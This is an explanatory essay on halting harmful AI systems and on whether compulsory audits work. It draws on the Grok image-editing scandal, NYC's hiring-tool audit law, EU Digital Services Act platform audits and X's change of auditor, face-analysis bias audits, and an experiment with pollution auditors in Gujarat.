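Suppose a week without Grok's photo editing would cause users one unit of inconvenience, while another week of abuse would do 20 units of damage. A halt would then make sense if the probability of abuse were above about 5%. For a tool that warns nurses when patients are getting worse, switching off a good tool might do three times as much damage as leaving a bad one on. The hospital should then be more than 75% sure the tool is bad before switching it off. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the calculation shouldn't be used to excuse a plainly unlawful practice. But the threshold depends on the harms on each side, so "wait for proof" and "stop at the first complaint" are both bad general rules.

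It also favours narrow halts, which do less harm if they turn out to be a mistake. Ofcom says it would seldom ask a court to block a whole site, because doing so affects free expression. Blocking X to stop a photo editor would have silenced millions of people who had never used the editor, while switching off only the editor would have had almost no effect on them.

The city can do the same with its fraud model. Suppose caseworkers recheck a random 50 of the latest stopped payments and find that 30 were mistakes. The sample is small, but the true share of mistakes is very likely above 45%. That is plenty of evidence to restore payments the same day, while the model keeps running and auditors look for the cause. It isn't enough to prove discrimination or decide whether the city should ever use the model again.

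Whoever orders a halt should also preserve the evidence. Musk responded to the scandal by saying that if something unexpected happens, "we fix the bug immediately". A quick fix is welcome, but if it overwrites the faulty version, nobody may be able to find out what went wrong or whom it harmed. The company should restrict access, save a copy of the system and its logs, and only then make repairs.

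### Who can appeal

Companies have strong rights to be heard and to appeal when an authority halts a system. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, which also governs halts under the AI Act, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The company can then challenge the decision in a national court. If the AI Office made the decision, the case goes instead to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

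Companies' rights to defend themselves before a ban cause much of the delay. Without them, regulators would sometimes ban the wrong product, and a government could use the power to ban against a platform that carried its critics. Interim measures are a better answer to delay than removing these rights, because they protect people while the company prepares its defence. They should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator produces more evidence.

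People harmed by a system have less power. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. The Act sets no deadline for a decision and provides no appeal of its own if the authority does nothing. A woman who found a fake nude photograph of herself on X in January could report it to the platform, the police and the regulator, but none of the main investigations let her demand that X switch off the feature that day. She would have had to ask a court for an injunction, probably at her own expense.

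## Checking whether audits prevent harm

X had gone through two rounds of outside audits by the time its users began using Grok to undress people in images. The audits may still have prevented other harms, but nobody keeps a record of harms that were prevented. To find out whether audits work, researchers have to compare systems before and after an audit, or check whether companies that must commission audits do so and act on the results. Few researchers have tried, and the most encouraging results come from an audit that no company commissioned.

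### Face analysis, before and after

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They ran products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but more than 20% of the darker-skinned women.

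Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, adding systems from Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up | Errors on all faces, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in first audit) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
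| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and each had improved most for the group it had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, performed about as well as the named companies had before that audit. This suggests that being named made a difference, and that competitors were slow to fix a problem that had been in the newspapers for months.

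This comparison is weaker than the one between two cities in the fraud example because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos at the start. They may have been worse all along, or improving at the same rate as the named companies. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, so some of their improvement might not carry over to other faces.

A system can score better on an audit without causing less harm. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's gender is a different function from matching a face to a name. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, a year after the follow-up audit appeared, because of a false match by other companies' software.

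The largest change came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police without a federal law regulating its use. Critics already had figures from the audits, but the companies probably acted when they did because of the protests.

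### What New York requires of employers

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists employers' main duties. They may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

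The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the group selected at the highest rate. At the supermarket chain's cut-off of 85, the hiring tool selected 60 women for every 100 men from equal numbers of female and male applicants, so the ratio for women was 0.6. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination.

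Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the chain could publish its 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might well lose a discrimination case. The city expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to choose fairer tools so they wouldn't lose applicants.

### What 155 students found

For this to work, applicants have to be able to find the audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 Cornell University students to look for them in the autumn of 2023. Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. After the researchers had checked the results and written to the employers, they had this tally:

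| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by not posting an audit. Some probably don't use such tools, and others may notify candidates by email, which the law allows. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, because the definition includes only tools whose score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues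 use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has a financial reason to do this. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

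The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reports omitted about a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous people.

The students sampled employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so their study is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. They also searched only four months after enforcement began, when some companies were still looking for an auditor. But the law's later history gives little reason to think things improved quickly.

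### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years, calling the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the main findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

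One test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, report Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper sells legal advice to employers, so both gain if employers expect tougher enforcement. Their accounts of the Comptroller's findings agree.)

The department had not wanted to regulate AI. Six months earlier, its commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner added that it had not received many complaints.

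Smuha's "knowledge gap" and a hotline that misdirects callers would both keep the number of complaints low. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better training, closer review of audits and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why complaints are rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Without those two changes, better training will have little effect because staff will have few complaints to handle.

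Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and a new mayor has given it more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, predicts tougher investigations and lists hiring tools among the things companies should review. The department's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it will have to divide its attention between those and hiring tools.

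Other states have been reluctant to copy the audit requirement. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut based its new law partly on New York's but left out compulsory bias audits. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people about a tool and what data it uses, and courts may consider an employer's bias testing when someone sues. In January 2026, Illinois made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. Illinois employers don't have to commission an audit, but they have a strong reason to do so before an applicant sues.

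### What platform auditors concluded

The European Commission designates the large platforms that must be audited under the Digital Services Act, so platforms can't decide for themselves that they are out of scope. They have published three rounds of outside audits, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* summarises the first two with figures from the accounting firm KPMG, which sells these audits and would benefit if they appeared to work.

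| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These auditors do judge against their clients, and in the second round they gave 19 services a negative overall opinion. KPMG lists Snapchat's opinion as positive with comments, and only that of Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, as fully positive. Only 6% of the individual judgements were negative, so most services must have failed on a few points and passed on the rest.

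In the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms rarely failed on risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports for their conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments, and only the platform X received a negative one. The auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk it identified with a countermeasure, and had paperwork that followed the law. They seldom judged whether the platform had underestimated a risk or whether the countermeasure worked.

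At least three auditors recommended clearer internal rules about when a new feature needs its own risk assessment before launch. In those recommendations, none of them named a particular feature that should have been assessed but wasn't. The Commission is now asking whether this happened with Grok.

The auditors' deference to the platforms is understandable, because nobody has settled what counts as an adequate assessment of a risk to elections. But it let each company largely define the standard for its own audit.

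The second round's better results are also hard to interpret. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to exclude obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. The negative share can therefore fall when an auditor withholds judgement. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two rounds and found no meaningful change in how they describe and address threats to elections and public debate. The platforms may have become better at documenting their compliance without doing much more about one of the largest societal harms the law covers.

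The third round should be more demanding, at least formally, because its scope now includes the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for platforms that have signed it. The reports are still hard for outsiders to read. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them legalistic and lengthy, and describe a public tool that Tech Policy Press has built to let AI assistants search them and cite the page. The tool makes it easier to compare what 20 companies wrote about the same risk, but it can't show what they left out.

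### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithm, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately but couldn't produce the assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should have considered whether it also created risks.

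X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was already investigating its compliance with the same duties and might reach a different view. X hired BDO for the next audit.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group advises that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is investigating, since the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Auditors did this for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round, and BDO later did it for X.

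The advice has some logic, because an auditor who clears a platform a month before the Commission fines it will look foolish and may be sued. But it means auditors say nothing where there is most reason for concern. Albert points out that if they also say nothing during appeals, their silence could last for years.

BDO's report came out in late November 2025, just before the Grok scandal. Even a bolder auditor might not have prevented the scandal, because the audit covered an earlier period and FTI's negative findings hadn't led X to change. But readers couldn't tell from the latest audit whether X was managing its risks.

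Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some EU audit rules require it to keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients. AliExpress also changed auditors. The problem is that a company can choose when to switch and which auditor to hire next.

### Which audits lead to action

The face-analysis audits were unusual in producing a visible result. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with examples from journalists, civil society, governments, consultancies and law firms. They found that only some had led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall, a change in company policy or a new law, and described such effects as "fairly uncommon".

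The sample consists mostly of computing conference papers and leaves out journals such as Science, where Obermeyer and colleagues published their audit of the health-care algorithm. In response to that audit, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data and worked with the researchers on an alternative, which reduced the disparity by 84% in a test. The sample may therefore miss some of the most influential audits, but it is a reasonable guide to what follows an ordinary audit.

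Birhane and colleagues distinguish auditors who have a contract with the company they audit from those who don't. Auditors with a contract often have a legal mandate, but they tend to look for breaches of existing rules and to protect the company from liability. Auditors without a contract choose their own questions on behalf of the people affected, but companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods.

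Auditors also have to keep working after they take the measurements. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into discovering harms, choosing a standard, analysing performance, and communicating the results to people who can act on them. The face-analysis auditors did all of this. They named the companies, used a standard that any reader could understand, and went back to check. New York's law requires the analysis but leaves the result on a web page that trained students struggled to find.

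Audits may also have weak results because auditors often examine a model and ignore the organisation around it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that covers both. The assessor identifies who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, interviews those people with a set list of questions, scores the system against good practice and writes a report with recommendations. The team tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts.

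The trial found problems specific to each system, and the experts responded positively overall. But the team was testing its own design, on two systems, without a comparison group. Kim and colleagues say they haven't established that a better process causes better outcomes. Finding out would require following many systems for years. Until then, the housing agency can treat the procedure as a sensible way to find faults, but not as a guarantee that tenants will be better off.

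### The company pays

In most compulsory audits, the audited company hires the auditor. This is a basic weakness because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be.

The best evidence on whether audits prevent harm comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid all auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements.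 In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report. This is rare experimental evidence that the design of an audit can affect the harm itself.

The result applies to some AI audits better than others. The comparison is fairly close for a hiring tool, because a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratios from the same records, much as a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again. It is weaker for harms such as damage to public debate, which no one can measure in the same way. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment and how much from the repeat checks.

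Companies can also control audits in ways other than paying the auditor. A New York employer can decide that its tool needs no audit, and a software company can have its tool tested only at the cut-off where it looks fair. Even an honest auditor can't correct either problem if the contract doesn't cover it.

### Making auditors more independent

Auditing firms tend to favour accreditation as the remedy, and established firms gain from it if it keeps out cheaper rivals. It would help buyers who can't tell a competent auditor from a bad one. It would do less to prevent leniency, because a company could still look for the most lenient firm on the approved list. BDO is a large, established accounting firm, yet Albert notes that a British regulator had recently fined it £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in a case unrelated to X.

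That fine is a better argument for an oversight body, which inspects auditors' files and can punish auditors. The United States set one up for company accounts in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed or tolerated the fraud. The New York Comptroller did something similar by rechecking the 32 hiring audits, but only once. An oversight body would recheck audits every year, and auditors would know that it might choose theirs.

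It would need standards to inspect against. David Manheim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that publishing more auditing standards can do harm, because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. They propose a permanent board that would keep standards current and extend audits to the whole development process, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear energy and finance. Such a board could tell platform auditors what an adequate assessment of election risks contains, so that they no longer had to rely on the platform's own definition. The audited companies and their auditors could come to dominate the board, but without a public board the audit firms write the guidance themselves, as they already do through the European Contact Group.

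Changing who pays would deal with the conflict of interest most directly. A regulator could collect a fee from every platform, put it in a common fund and assign the auditors. Because so few firms do this work, random assignment might send a platform an auditor that also advises it on tax, so the regulator would have to check for such ties. A milder option would let the platform choose its auditor but fix the appointment for perhaps four years and allow a change only with the regulator's consent. X could still have disagreed with FTI in public, but it would have needed that consent to replace FTI after one critical report.

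None of these changes would help auditors whom no company has hired, who need access to data and protection from retaliation. The Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025 on how vetted researchers can obtain non-public data from very large platforms. Those rules favour people at recognised research institutions, so a claimants' organisation or a newspaper might have to find a university partner. The rules also don't cover hiring tools or welfare models. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need permission to test face-analysis products because anyone could submit photographs, but a rejected applicant who sent a supermarket a thousand test CVs would risk trouble.

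New York's cheapest improvements would probably come before any of this. The city could require employers to file each audit in one public register, and to file a signed explanation if they use a scoring tool but think the law doesn't cover it. It could then recheck a random sample of the audits and explanations. Researchers would then know how many employers use these tools, and employers could no longer hide an audit by leaving it off their website.

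### Whether compulsory audits are worth their cost

Critics of compulsory audits have considerable evidence for their view. New York employers pay every year for a calculation whose result has no legal minimum. Few applicants will ever see that result, and the employers' own lawyers may advise hiding it. The platforms' audits are much larger, but they have mostly confirmed that procedures exist. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed an investigation that it had opened before the first audit was published. An audit can also do damage if a clean report reassures people who should be worried, or if the money spent on paperwork would otherwise have paid for better data.

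Regulation can also change behaviour in ways that are hard to evaluate. One company told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it doesn't use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. The law worked if those tools were biased, but the company's human recruiters may be no fairer, as was the case with Amsterdam's caseworkers. No law requires the company to publish data on bias among its recruiters.

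The audits tried under these laws have been weak, because employers control the scope in New York and platforms can replace their auditors in Europe. Products improved when outsiders chose the target in the face-analysis case, and pollution fell in Gujarat when the researchers made auditors independent of their clients. It would be premature to give up on compulsory audits before a government has tried one with independently paid auditors, a clear standard and regular rechecks.

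The cost of auditing also depends on how the work is divided. Suppose 200 employers use the same hiring tool and each pays $10,000 a year to have it audited, for a total of $2 million. If the developer instead paid $100,000 for one thorough audit, and each employer spent $500 counting whom it selects at its own cut-off, the total would be $200,000. If an unfair rejection costs an applicant $200 on average, the cheaper scheme would have to prevent five such rejections per employer each year to offset its cost, compared with 50 for the more expensive one.

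Those figures are invented, and they assume that someone fixes the tool when the audit finds a fault. If only one finding in ten led to a repair, the cheaper scheme would need to uncover 50 unfair rejections per employer instead of five. A city that wants value for its employers' money should therefore put at least as much effort into following up bad results as into the audit. It could start by opening an investigation whenever a published ratio falls below 0.8.
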